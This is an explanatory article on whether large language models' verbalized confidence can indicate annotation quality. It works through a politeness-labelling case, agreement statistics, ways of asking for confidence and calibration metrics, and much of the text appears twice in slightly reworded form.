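# Verbalized confidence of large language models as a sign of annotation quality

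## How a language model labels a text and states its confidence

Text annotation means assigning a category, or label, to a piece of text according to written instructions. Political scientists label headlines by their stance on global warming, linguists label words by grammatical function, and companies label customer messages by topic. This used to require either people to read every text or a program trained for that one task. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a researcher can instead describe the categories in ordinary language, send the model one text at a time, and get a label back in seconds.

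Some of the model's labels are wrong, and the labels alone don't show which ones. So researchers often ask the model to also state the probability that its label is correct. They call this number verbalized confidence, or stated confidence. If high numbers go with correct labels, a team can keep the confident labels and have people review the rest. Whether they do depends partly on what "correct" means.

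### Labels, annotators and agreement

In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to rate the politeness of almost 11,000 requests. The requests came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and from Wikipedia, where one editor's request to another contained the words "Could we find a less complex name". Five US-based workers rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", as if a co-worker had sent it by email. Some people push a slider to its ends more readily than others, so the researchers put each worker's scores on a common scale before averaging the five scores for each request.

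The researchers turned the averages of five slider positions into two categories by calling the top quarter of requests polite and the bottom quarter impolite. The workers' ratings support their decision to leave out the middle half. Among the Wikipedia requests, all five workers agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for 51% of the top quarter and 62% of the bottom quarter, but for only 3% and 8% of the two quarters in between. The request about the name could plausibly have fallen in any quarter. Requests with "could" or "would" scored well above average for politeness, while requests with "we" or "our" scored hardly above it, and this request has words from both pairs.

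Labels like these, the human labels against which researchers score a model, are called reference labels, or often gold labels. They do not always come from crowd workers. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested 48 models on nine tasks, mostly with labels from specialists. For a set of eighteenth-century letters, one annotator assigned grammatical tags, a second checked them, and they discussed unclear cases together. In the same study, each film-review snippet took its "positive" or "negative" label from the rating of the full review, and nobody judged the snippet itself. Tichý and colleagues point out that a match with reference labels measures conformity to a working definition and cannot show that the definition is sound. For the Wikipedia request, a match would mean that the model's label agreed with the average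 judgment of five crowd workers.

The simplest score is the share of labels that match. It flatters a model when one category is common: if 90% of requests were polite, a program that always answered "polite" would match 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two annotators, p_o, with the agreement p_e that they would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

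κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The program that always answers "polite" has p_o = 0.9 and p_e = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. Kappa requires categories, so Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used correlations to compare their workers' slider scores.

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label 5,480 requests from this corpus and got a kappa of 0.39 against the human labels. The polite and impolite classes together contain exactly 5,480 requests, half in each class. This makes p_e 0.5 whatever mix of labels the model produces, so a kappa of 0.39 means that about 70% of the labels matched. New crowd workers, three to a request with their scores averaged, matched 87% on Wikipedia and 81% on Stack Exchange.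 The hope is that stated confidence can help find the roughly 30% of the model's labels that were wrong by the reference standard.

### How the model produces a label

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Gligorić and colleagues reduced labelling to a single step by asking for a one-letter answer. Their prompt began "Is the following text polite? Output either A or B", where A meant polite and B impolite, and then gave the request to be labelled. They included no worked examples and left the temperature, which controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one, at its default of 1. At that temperature, the model can label the same request A on one run and B on the next.

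Everything in the prompt affects the label, so a score describes the combination of a model and a prompt. In the study by Tichý and colleagues, the instructions ranged from two sentences for the film reviews to a complete list of grammatical tags with many examples.

### Four ways to ask for confidence

Researchers have asked for confidence in four main forms. The prompts below condense them for the politeness case.

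| Way of asking | Short prompt | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| In the same answer | "Is this request polite or impolite? Give the label and the probability that it is correct." | A label and a number |
| In a second question | "The label given was: polite. What is the probability that this label is correct?" | A number |
| As a probability vector | "Give the probability of each label. The probabilities must add up to 1." | One number per category |
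| In words | "Give the label and say how sure you are: almost certain, fairly sure, unsure or guessing." | A label and a phrase |

Asking for the label and the confidence together takes only one call to the model. The benchmarking tool of Tichý and colleagues works this way. It requests a structured reply with the label, the confidence, an optional explanation and a copy of the words to be labelled, so that a program can detect a correctly formatted reply about the wrong words. The order of the fields matters in principle, because the model writes from left to right and the confidence can depend on the label only if the label comes first.

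The second question can be asked in different ways. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, continued the same conversation and asked for "the probability that your guess is correct". Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried opening a new session and showing the model the question with a "possible answer". They reasoned that people spot errors more easily in other people's work than in their own, and that a model might too if nothing marked the answer as its own.

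A probability vector adds information to the top label's confidence only when there are three or more categories, since with two, the chance of "impolite" is one minus the chance of "polite". For example, a headline may agree with a statement, disagree with it or stay neutral. A vector of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and a vector of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give the same label with the same confidence, but the first shows a near tie between two categories and the second a more general uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines whether keeping all the category probabilities, and not only the top label, improves the statistics that researchers compute afterwards. Tian and colleagues used a similar method, asking for several guesses with a probability for each. They drew on a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Their prompt did not require the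 probabilities to add up to 1.

Researchers must convert confidence stated in words into numbers before they can compare it with accuracy. Tian and colleagues gave the model a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They assigned each phrase a number in two ways, one based on a survey of 123 people and the other on the model's accuracy when it used the phrase. A model may not interpret such phrases as people do, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studies whether it does, using probability words presented without a speaker or context.

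*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* compared stated confidence across datasets, models and prompts, and found that its reliability depends strongly on how the model is asked for it.

### What kind of number it is

A language model generates its stated confidence as text, by the same process that it uses to pick a label. Nothing requires a number such as "0.9" to match a measurement inside the model, and the model may not give a number at all. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that some free-text replies contain no confidence that a program can extract, and treats this as a separate failure from bad calibration.

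Two other signals of certainty are easy to confuse with it. Token probability is the probability that the model assigned internally to the token standing for the label, here the letter A. Repeat agreement is how often the model gives the same label when someone asks again, perhaps in other words. Xiong and colleagues write it as the share of M repeated answers that equal the original one:

C = (number of repeats with the same label) / M

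For the request about the name, a model might write "polite, 0.9" while the letter A had a token probability of 0.72 and eight of ten repeats came back "polite". The three numbers can differ because they measure different things. When the label is a single token, the prompt stays fixed, the temperature is 1 and the model writes no reasoning first, repeated sampling estimates the token probability, so repeat agreement and token probability converge. Stated confidence is not tied to either of them in this way. It is popular in large part because it is convenient, since many commercial models do not provide token probabilities and any model can write a number.

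A language model may form its confidence before it is asked to state it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered trivia questions. It found an internal signal of confidence that formed right after the answer, before the model had received any request for a rating. When the researchers replaced that signal with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The internal activity just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures built from token probabilities together explained only 10%. The stated confidence therefore draws on systematic information that token probabilities mostly miss.

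Stated confidence can be systematic without being accurate, though. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, could read both stated confidence and accuracy from a model's internal activity, but the two lay in almost unrelated directions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, with no hint of a later task. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability, in the models where Kumaran could measure it, mostly predicted both about equally well. If this holds for labels, which Kumaran did not test, a 0.9 next to "polite" is better evidence that the model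 will stand by that label than that the crowd workers agreed with it.

### When the question is about the text and not the label

In their politeness task, Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4o a second question: "How likely is it that the following text is", followed by the label it had just given. They asked for a number between 0 and 1, meaning the chance that the label was correct. But politeness comes in degrees, so the question can also be read as "how polite is this text?" This is an analysis of the wording, not an experimental result.

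A model's stated confidence can be read as the degree of politeness or as the chance that the label is right, and the two can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose "Could we find a less complex name" is only mildly polite, but nearly every reader would call it polite. Its degree of politeness might be 0.6, and the chance that "polite" is the right label 0.95. If the model reports 0.6, a team that has people check everything below 0.8 would check this label unnecessarily. Sarcasm produces the opposite error. A request with three thank-yous can look extremely polite while readers split over whether it is an insult, so a high score for politeness would let an uncertain label go unchecked.

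With two categories, a cluster of values below 0.5 would suggest that the model is stating a degree rather than a chance. A chance of 0.3 for the label just given makes no sense, because it implies that the other label is more likely, whereas a degree of 0.3 would mean that the text is a little polite. At temperature 1, however, some values below 0.5 will also arise because sampling drew the less probable letter.

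Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels were more accurate where its numbers were higher. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the numbers, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o was rating its confidence in the label or how polite or impolite the text was. Crowd workers agreed far more often about very polite and very impolite requests than about those in the middle, so a rating of the text would probably rise with accuracy too. The study's other two tasks, stance on global warming and political leaning, also involve degrees. Tian and colleagues' wording avoids the ambiguity by asking about the guess rather than the text. The ambiguity also doesn't arise when the categories have no degrees, as in Tichý and colleagues' task of deciding whether an Old English noun is singular or plural.

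### Where the idea came from

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They credit the writer Gwern Branwen with an earlier demonstration on trivia questions, in 2020. They objected that token probability measures uncertainty over wording, so a true claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing. They wanted a model to state its confidence in the claim itself, as people do when they say they are 90% sure.

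The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to state its confidence. They measured its accuracy on many kinds of addition and subtraction problems, then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which that accuracy followed the answer as its confidence. They acknowledge that this method is blunt, since 10 × 10 would get a low number just because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. The training still carried over to new questions such as naming a prime number below 208, where the average squared error of the stated probabilities was 22.0 on a percentage scale, against 37.4 for token probability and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division the advantage disappeared, with errors of 15.5 for stated probability, 10.4 for token probability and 15.3 for the constant guess. In another version, the model stated its confidence in words. Replacing "lowest",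 "low" and so on with names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better, so the model had learned what each word stood for from its training examples, with no visible help from the word's ordinary meaning.

Most people who label texts with a model today do no such training, but Tian and colleagues showed that even without it, a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy more closely than token probability does. They tested chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer and tends to distort token probabilities. On trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT was 0.140 with token probability and 0.068 with stated confidence. For GPT-4, the gap fell from 0.078 to 0.024.

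The "token probability" in this result was an estimate from ten repeated answers, since the companies did not release the real one, so the comparison is closer to one with repeat agreement. The gap also depended heavily on how the question was asked. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's gap was 0.234 when it gave one guess and its probability together, and 0.065 when it gave four guesses with probabilities. When it gave a single guess and was asked for the probability in a second question, the gap was 0.340, worse than the 0.256 from repeated answers. Gligorić and colleagues applied this two-step method to labelling, citing Tian and colleagues, but on these questions it produced a larger gap than asking for the guess and probability together.

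Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional law, and found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. They suspect that models imitate the way people talk about being sure. GPT-4 did best, but its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of maths problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its confidence was therefore close to its overall accuracy, but could not be used to tell which answers were wrong.

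Tian's and Xiong's findings are largely compatible, because stated confidence can be more accurate than a poor alternative and still be much too high. The studies also used different questions, with Tian testing mostly factual recall and Xiong mostly reasoning.

Those models are old now, but newer ones still have the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 recent models, and two of them stated better probabilities than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. The problem looks especially bad in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

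### Why facts are not labels

Nearly all of this early evidence comes from questions with one right answer. Tian and colleagues restrict their conclusions to short factual questions, and Xiong and colleagues to questions with a unique true answer. The results may not carry over to annotation for several reasons, which do not all imply the same kind of difference.

The most important difference between labelling and trivia is that a model can understand a text and still give the wrong label, whereas a model that gets a capital city wrong is missing a fact. If it calls a request polite when the reference label is "impolite", it may simply have drawn the line in a different place. The reference labels also rest partly on a setting that GPT-4o could not take into account, because the crowd workers imagined an email from a co-worker and the prompt mentioned neither. A model can make such errors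 consistently and confidently, since the case may be clear by the standard it applies, so I expect stated confidence to be worst at catching them.

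## How a language model labels a text and states its confidence

Text annotation means assigning a category, or label, to a piece of text according to written instructions. Political scientists label headlines by their stance on global warming, linguists label words by grammatical function, and companies label customer messages by topic. This used to require either people to read every text or a program trained for that one task. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a researcher can instead describe the categories in ordinary language, send the model one text at a time, and get a label back in seconds.

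Some of those labels are wrong, and the labels alone don't show which. So researchers often ask the model to also give the probability that its label is correct. They call this verbalized confidence, or stated confidence. If labels with high stated confidence tend to be correct, a team can keep them and have people work on the rest. Whether they do depends partly on what "correct" means, which isn't obvious.

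### Labels, annotators and agreement

In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to rate the politeness of requests like one between Wikipedia editors that contained the words "Could we find a less complex name". They used almost 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Five US-based workers rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", as if a co-worker had sent it by email. Some people use the ends of a slider more readily than others, so the researchers put each worker's scores on a common scale before averaging the five.

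To turn the averages of five slider positions into two categories, the researchers called the top quarter of requests polite and the bottom quarter impolite. They left out the middle half because the workers rarely all agreed on it. Among the Wikipedia requests, all five workers chose the same side for 51% of the top quarter and 62% of the bottom quarter, but for only 3% and 8% of the two quarters in between. Requests with "could" or "would" scored well above average for politeness, while requests with "we" or "our" scored barely above it. The request about the name contains both kinds of words, so it could plausibly have landed in any quarter.

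Researchers score a model against human labels like these, which are called reference labels or gold labels. Not all reference labels come from crowds. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, mostly with labels from specialists' own research. For a set of eighteenth-century letters, one annotator assigned grammatical tags, a second checked them, and unclear cases were discussed jointly. For film-review snippets, nobody judged the snippets themselves, and each was labeled "positive" or "negative" according to the rating of the review it came from. Tichý and colleagues point out that a match with reference labels shows how well a model follows a working definition, but cannot show that the definition is sound. For the Wikipedia request, a match would mean that the model's label was on the same side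 as the average of five crowd workers' judgments.

The simplest score is the share of labels that match. It flatters a model when one category is common: if 90% of requests were polite, a program that always answered "polite" would match 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two annotators, p_o, with the agreement p_e that they would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions:

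κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The program that always answers "polite" has p_o = 0.9 and p_e = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. It applies to categorical labels, so Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used correlations to compare their workers' slider scores.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label 5,480 requests from this corpus and got a kappa of 0.39 against the human labels. That number of requests equals the combined size of the polite and impolite classes, which are equally large. With two equal classes, p_e is 0.5 whatever mix of labels the model produces, so a kappa of 0.39 means that about 70% of the labels matched. In the original study, the averaged scores of three new crowd workers per request matched the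 reference labels for 87% of Wikipedia requests and 81% of Stack Exchange requests. Stated confidence might help find the roughly 30% of GPT-4o's labels that were wrong by the human labels.

### How the model produces a label

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Gligorić and colleagues reduced labelling to one such step by having the model reply with a single letter. Their prompt began "Is the following text polite? Output either A or B", with A standing for polite and B for impolite, followed by the request to be labelled. They supplied no worked examples and left the temperature, which controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token, at its default of 1. At this temperature, the same request can get different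 labels on different runs.

Everything in the prompt can affect the label, so a score applies to a model used with a particular prompt. In the study by Tichý and colleagues, the instructions ranged from two sentences for the film reviews to a complete list of grammatical tags with many examples.

### Four ways to ask for confidence

Researchers have asked for confidence in four main forms. The prompts below condense them for the politeness case.

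| Way of asking | Short prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| In the same answer | "Is this request polite or impolite? Give the label and the probability that it is correct." | A label and a number |
| In a second question | "The label given was: polite. What is the probability that this label is correct?" | A number |
| As a probability vector | "Give the probability of each label. The probabilities must add up to 1." | One number per category |
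| In words | "Give the label and say how sure you are: almost certain, fairly sure, unsure or guessing." | A label and a phrase |

Asking for the label and the confidence together takes only one call to the model. The benchmarking tool of Tichý and colleagues works this way. It requests a structured reply with the label, the confidence, an optional explanation and a copy of the target words, which lets a program detect a well-formed answer about the wrong words. The order of the fields matters in principle, because the model writes from left to right and the confidence can depend on the written label only if it comes after it.

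The second question can be asked in different ways. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, continued the same conversation and asked for "the probability that your guess is correct". Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried a version that opens a new session and shows the model the original question with a "possible answer". They reasoned that people spot errors in other people's work more easily than in their own, and that something similar might be true of a model.

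With two categories, a probability vector adds nothing to the label and its confidence, since the chance of "impolite" is one minus the chance of "polite". With three, it can show how the remaining probability is divided. For example, a headline may agree with a statement, disagree with it or stay neutral. Vectors of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 and of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give the same label with the same confidence, but the first is split almost evenly between two categories, while the second shows a more general uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines whether keeping all the category probabilities, and not only the top label, improves the statistics that researchers compute afterwards. Tian and colleagues used a similar method. They asked for several guesses with a probability for each, following a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.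 Their prompt did not require the probabilities to add up to 1.

Researchers must convert confidence expressed in words into numbers before they can compare it with accuracy. Tian and colleagues gave the model a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and assigned each phrase a number in two ways, one based on a survey of 123 people and the other on the model's accuracy when it used the phrase. A model may interpret such phrases differently from people, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) studies this using probability words alone, without a speaker or context.

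*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* compared these scores across datasets, models and prompts, and found that their reliability depends strongly on how one asks for them.

### What kind of number it is

A language model generates its stated confidence as text, through the same process that generates the label. If it writes "A" as the label and "0.9" as its confidence, nothing requires that number to match a measurement inside the model. The model may also fail to generate a number at all. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats a free-text reply from which a program can't extract a confidence as a separate failure from bad calibration.

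Two other signals of certainty are easy to confuse with it. Token probability is the probability that the model assigned internally to the token standing for the label, here the letter A. Repeat agreement is how often the model gives the same label when someone asks again, perhaps in other words. Xiong and colleagues define it as the share of M repeated answers that equal the original one:

C = (number of repeats with the same label) / M

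For the request about the name, a model might write "polite, 0.9" while the letter A had a token probability of 0.72 and eight of ten repeats came back "polite". These figures can differ without any error because they measure different things. With enough repeats, repeat agreement does approach the token probability if the label is a single token, the prompt stays fixed, the temperature is 1 and the model writes no reasoning first. Stated confidence has no similar mathematical link to either measure. It is popular largely because any model can write a number, while many commercial models do not provide token probabilities.

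A model's stated confidence can reflect an internal signal that forms before the model is asked for a rating, rather than a number made up on the spot. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered trivia questions. They found that a confidence signal formed right after the answer. When they replaced that signal with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal activity just after the answer explained 38%, so stated confidence reflects systematic information that token probabilities mostly don't capture.

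Stated confidence can be systematic without being accurate, though. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, could read both stated confidence and actual accuracy from a model's internal activity, but the model represented the two in almost unrelated directions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that stated confidence may reflect how committed a model is to its answer. Four ordinary models and four reasoning models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no hint of a later task. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to pass it on to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability, measured in the ordinary models, mostly predicted the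 two about equally well. If this holds for labels, which Kumaran did not test, a 0.9 next to "polite" is better evidence that the model will stand by "polite" than that the crowd workers agreed.

### When the question is about the text and not the label

After GPT-4o labeled a text in the politeness task, Gligorić and colleagues asked it a second question, "How likely is it that the following text is", followed by the label it had just given, and requested a number between 0 and 1. They meant the chance that the label was correct. But politeness comes in degrees, so the question can also be read as "how polite is this text?" The analysis that follows is based on the wording, not on experimental results.

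The degree of politeness and the chance that the label "polite" is right can differ even for ordinary requests. "Could we find a less complex name" might be only mildly polite, with a degree of 0.6, while nearly every reader would call it polite, so the label has a 0.95 chance of being right. If the model reports 0.6 as its confidence, a team that has people check everything below 0.8 would check this label unnecessarily. Sarcasm can produce the opposite error, in which a doubtful label goes unchecked. A request with three thank-yous can look extremely polite on the surface while readers split over whether it is an insult.

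A cluster of values below 0.5 would suggest that the model is reporting a degree, such as how polite the text is, rather than the chance that its label is correct. A degree of 0.3 means that the text is a little polite, but with two categories, a 0.3 chance for the label just given makes no sense because it implies that the other label is more likely. At temperature 1, some values below 0.5 will also arise because sampling sometimes draws the less probable letter.

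Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels were more accurate where the numbers it gave were higher. This makes the numbers useful, but it doesn't show whether the model was rating its confidence in the label or how strongly the text showed the trait. Crowd workers agreed far more often about very polite and very impolite requests than about those in the middle, so a rating of how polite or impolite a text is would probably rise with accuracy too. The study's other two tasks, labeling stance on global warming and political leaning, also involve matters of degree. Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity between confidence and degree by asking the model about its guess rather than the text. The ambiguity also doesn't arise when the labels have no degrees, as in one of Tichý and colleagues' tasks, deciding whether an Old English noun is singular or plural.

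### Where the idea came from

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They credit the writer Gwern Branwen with an earlier demonstration on trivia questions in 2020. They objected that token probability measures uncertainty over wording, so a true claim with many possible phrasings may have a low probability in each one. They wanted a model to state its confidence in the claim itself, as people do when they say they are 90% sure.

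Researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to state its confidence. They first measured its accuracy on many kinds of addition and subtraction problems, then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which each answer was followed by the model's accuracy on that kind of problem, given as its confidence. They acknowledge that this method is blunt, because an easy problem gets a low number if most problems of its kind are hard. The training still carried over to new questions, such as naming a prime number below 208. On these, the stated probabilities had an average squared error of 22.0 on a percentage scale, compared with 37.4 for token probability and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the advantage disappeared: the errors were 15.5, 10.4 and 15.3 respectively. In another version, the model stated its confidence in words. Replacing "lowest", "low" and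 so on with names such as "john" and "sam" gave very slightly better results, so the model had evidently learned what each word stood for from its training examples rather than from the word's ordinary meaning.

Most people who label texts with a model do no such training, but Tian and colleagues showed that even without it, a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy more closely than its token probabilities do. They tested chatbots that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer and can distort token probabilities. On trivia questions, the average gap between ChatGPT's confidence and its accuracy was 0.140 with token probabilities and 0.068 with stated confidence. For GPT-4, the gaps were 0.078 and 0.024.

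The "token probability" in that comparison was estimated from ten repeated answers, because many of the chatbots did not provide the real one, so it in effect measured how often the repeated answers agreed. The gap also depended heavily on how the question was asked. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's gap was 0.234 when it gave one guess and its probability together, and 0.065 when it gave four guesses with probabilities. When it gave a single guess and was then asked for the probability in a second question, the gap was 0.340, worse than the 0.256 from repeated answers. Gligorić and colleagues took their two-step labelling method from this study, although on these questions it produced a larger gap than asking for the guess and probability together.

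Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional law, and found that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. They suspect that models imitate how people express confidence. GPT-4 did best, but a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of maths problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its average confidence was close to its accuracy, but because its confidence never varied, it could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

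The two studies do not really contradict each other, because stated confidence can be better than a poor alternative and still be much too high. The questions also differed, with factual recall in one study and mostly reasoning in the other.

Newer models still have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two stated better probabilities than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random baseline, and the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its results. Small models look especially bad. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

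### Why facts are not labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known right answer. Tian and colleagues limit their conclusions to short factual questions, and Xiong and colleagues limit theirs to questions with only one true answer. There are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to annotation. Some suggest that stated confidence would be less reliable there, and others that it would be more reliable.

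The most important difference is that labelling has a kind of error that trivia lacks. A model that gets a capital city wrong is missing a fact, but one that labels a request polite when the reference label is "impolite" may have understood the language and drawn the line in a different place. The crowd workers imagined an email from a co-worker. The prompt for GPT-4o mentioned neither, so the reference labels rest partly on a setting the model was not given. Such errors can recur from run to run, and stated confidence is probably least useful for detecting them.

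Labelling also offers few options, so a blind guess is right more often than on a trivia question, where it is almost always wrong. Between polite and impolite, it is right half the time. A model that always states 90% confidence is therefore less overconfident in a two-way task. It overstates its accuracy by 20 points if 70% of its labels match, compared with 60 points on trivia questions of which it gets 30% right. The original argument against token probability is also much weaker when the whole answer is one letter, because there are no paraphrases for the probability to spread over. Token probability may therefore compare better with verbalized confidence in labelling than it did in open questions.

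The case for using stated confidence on labels has to come from labelling studies. The findings above do not show that it fails on labels, and Gligorić and colleagues found that accuracy rose with stated confidence in all three of their tasks.

### The argument for accepting confident labels

Teams that sort labels by stated confidence rely on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. Stated confidence tracks the chance that a label matches the reference label.
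2. It does so for the model, task and prompt in use.
3. A match with the reference label is what makes a label good.
4. So a team can accept confident labels and send the others to people.

The second step is separate from the first, because a pattern that holds for GPT-4o labeling headlines about global warming may fail for a small model labeling politeness, or for the same model after someone rewords the question. The third step concerns the human labels rather than the model. If it is false, even a perfect confidence score only predicts agreement with poor labels.

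Suppose a model labels the request "Could we find a less complex name" as "polite, 0.9". Anyone who accepts that label without checking it assumes that labels with a confidence of 0.9 match the reference more often than labels with 0.6, and often enough for the purpose. They also assume that this holds for their own prompt and requests, not just for trivia. Finally, they assume that five crowd workers, picturing an email from a colleague, set the right standard for a note between two Wikipedia editors.

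## What it means for stated confidence to be reliable

The argument for accepting confident labels assumes that stated confidence tracks the chance of a match with the reference label. "Tracks" can refer to two properties, and a model can have either without the other. Stated confidence is calibrated if it equals the actual match rate, so that 90% of the labels with a confidence of 0.9 match. It has ranking ability, also called discrimination, if correct labels tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers are.

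*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the definition of calibration to Dawid's 1982 work on forecasters, and the distinction between calibration and "refinement", which is closely related to ranking ability, to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

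### Three formulas

Take N labels. Label i has a stated confidence c_i between 0 and 1 and a score z_i, which is 1 if the label matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, define perfect calibration as

P(z = 1 | c) = c

for the confidence values that the model uses. To estimate how far a model is from this, researchers usually sort the labels into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. They then compare the average confidence in each bin (conf_b) with the share of labels in it that are correct (acc_b). Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels n_b in each bin:

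ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. It doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct label adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong label adds 0.81. Lin, Hilton and Evans used the same measure, on a percentage scale, for GPT-3's arithmetic.

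AUROC measures ranking ability. It is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct labels accepted against the share of wrong labels accepted as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(c_correct > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_correct = c_wrong)

The figure of about 63% that Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-4 was an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score would therefore leave it unchanged.

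All three formulas depend on what z is scored against. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of annotation, computes ECE against four targets: the model's own label on a repeated run, its label under another task design, one person's label, and the majority label of several people. It states which target each result uses.

### Two models with 1,000 labels each

Suppose models A and B each assign 1,000 labels. Model A gives a confidence of 0.85 for every label, and 850 are right. Model B gives a confidence of 0.99 for 700 labels, of which 665 are right, and 0.95 for the other 300, of which 180 are right.

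| | Model A | Model B | Model B, numbers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.85 on all 1,000 | 0.99 on 700, 0.95 on 300 | 0.95 on 700, 0.60 on 300 |
| Correct labels | 850 | 845 | 845 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.105 |

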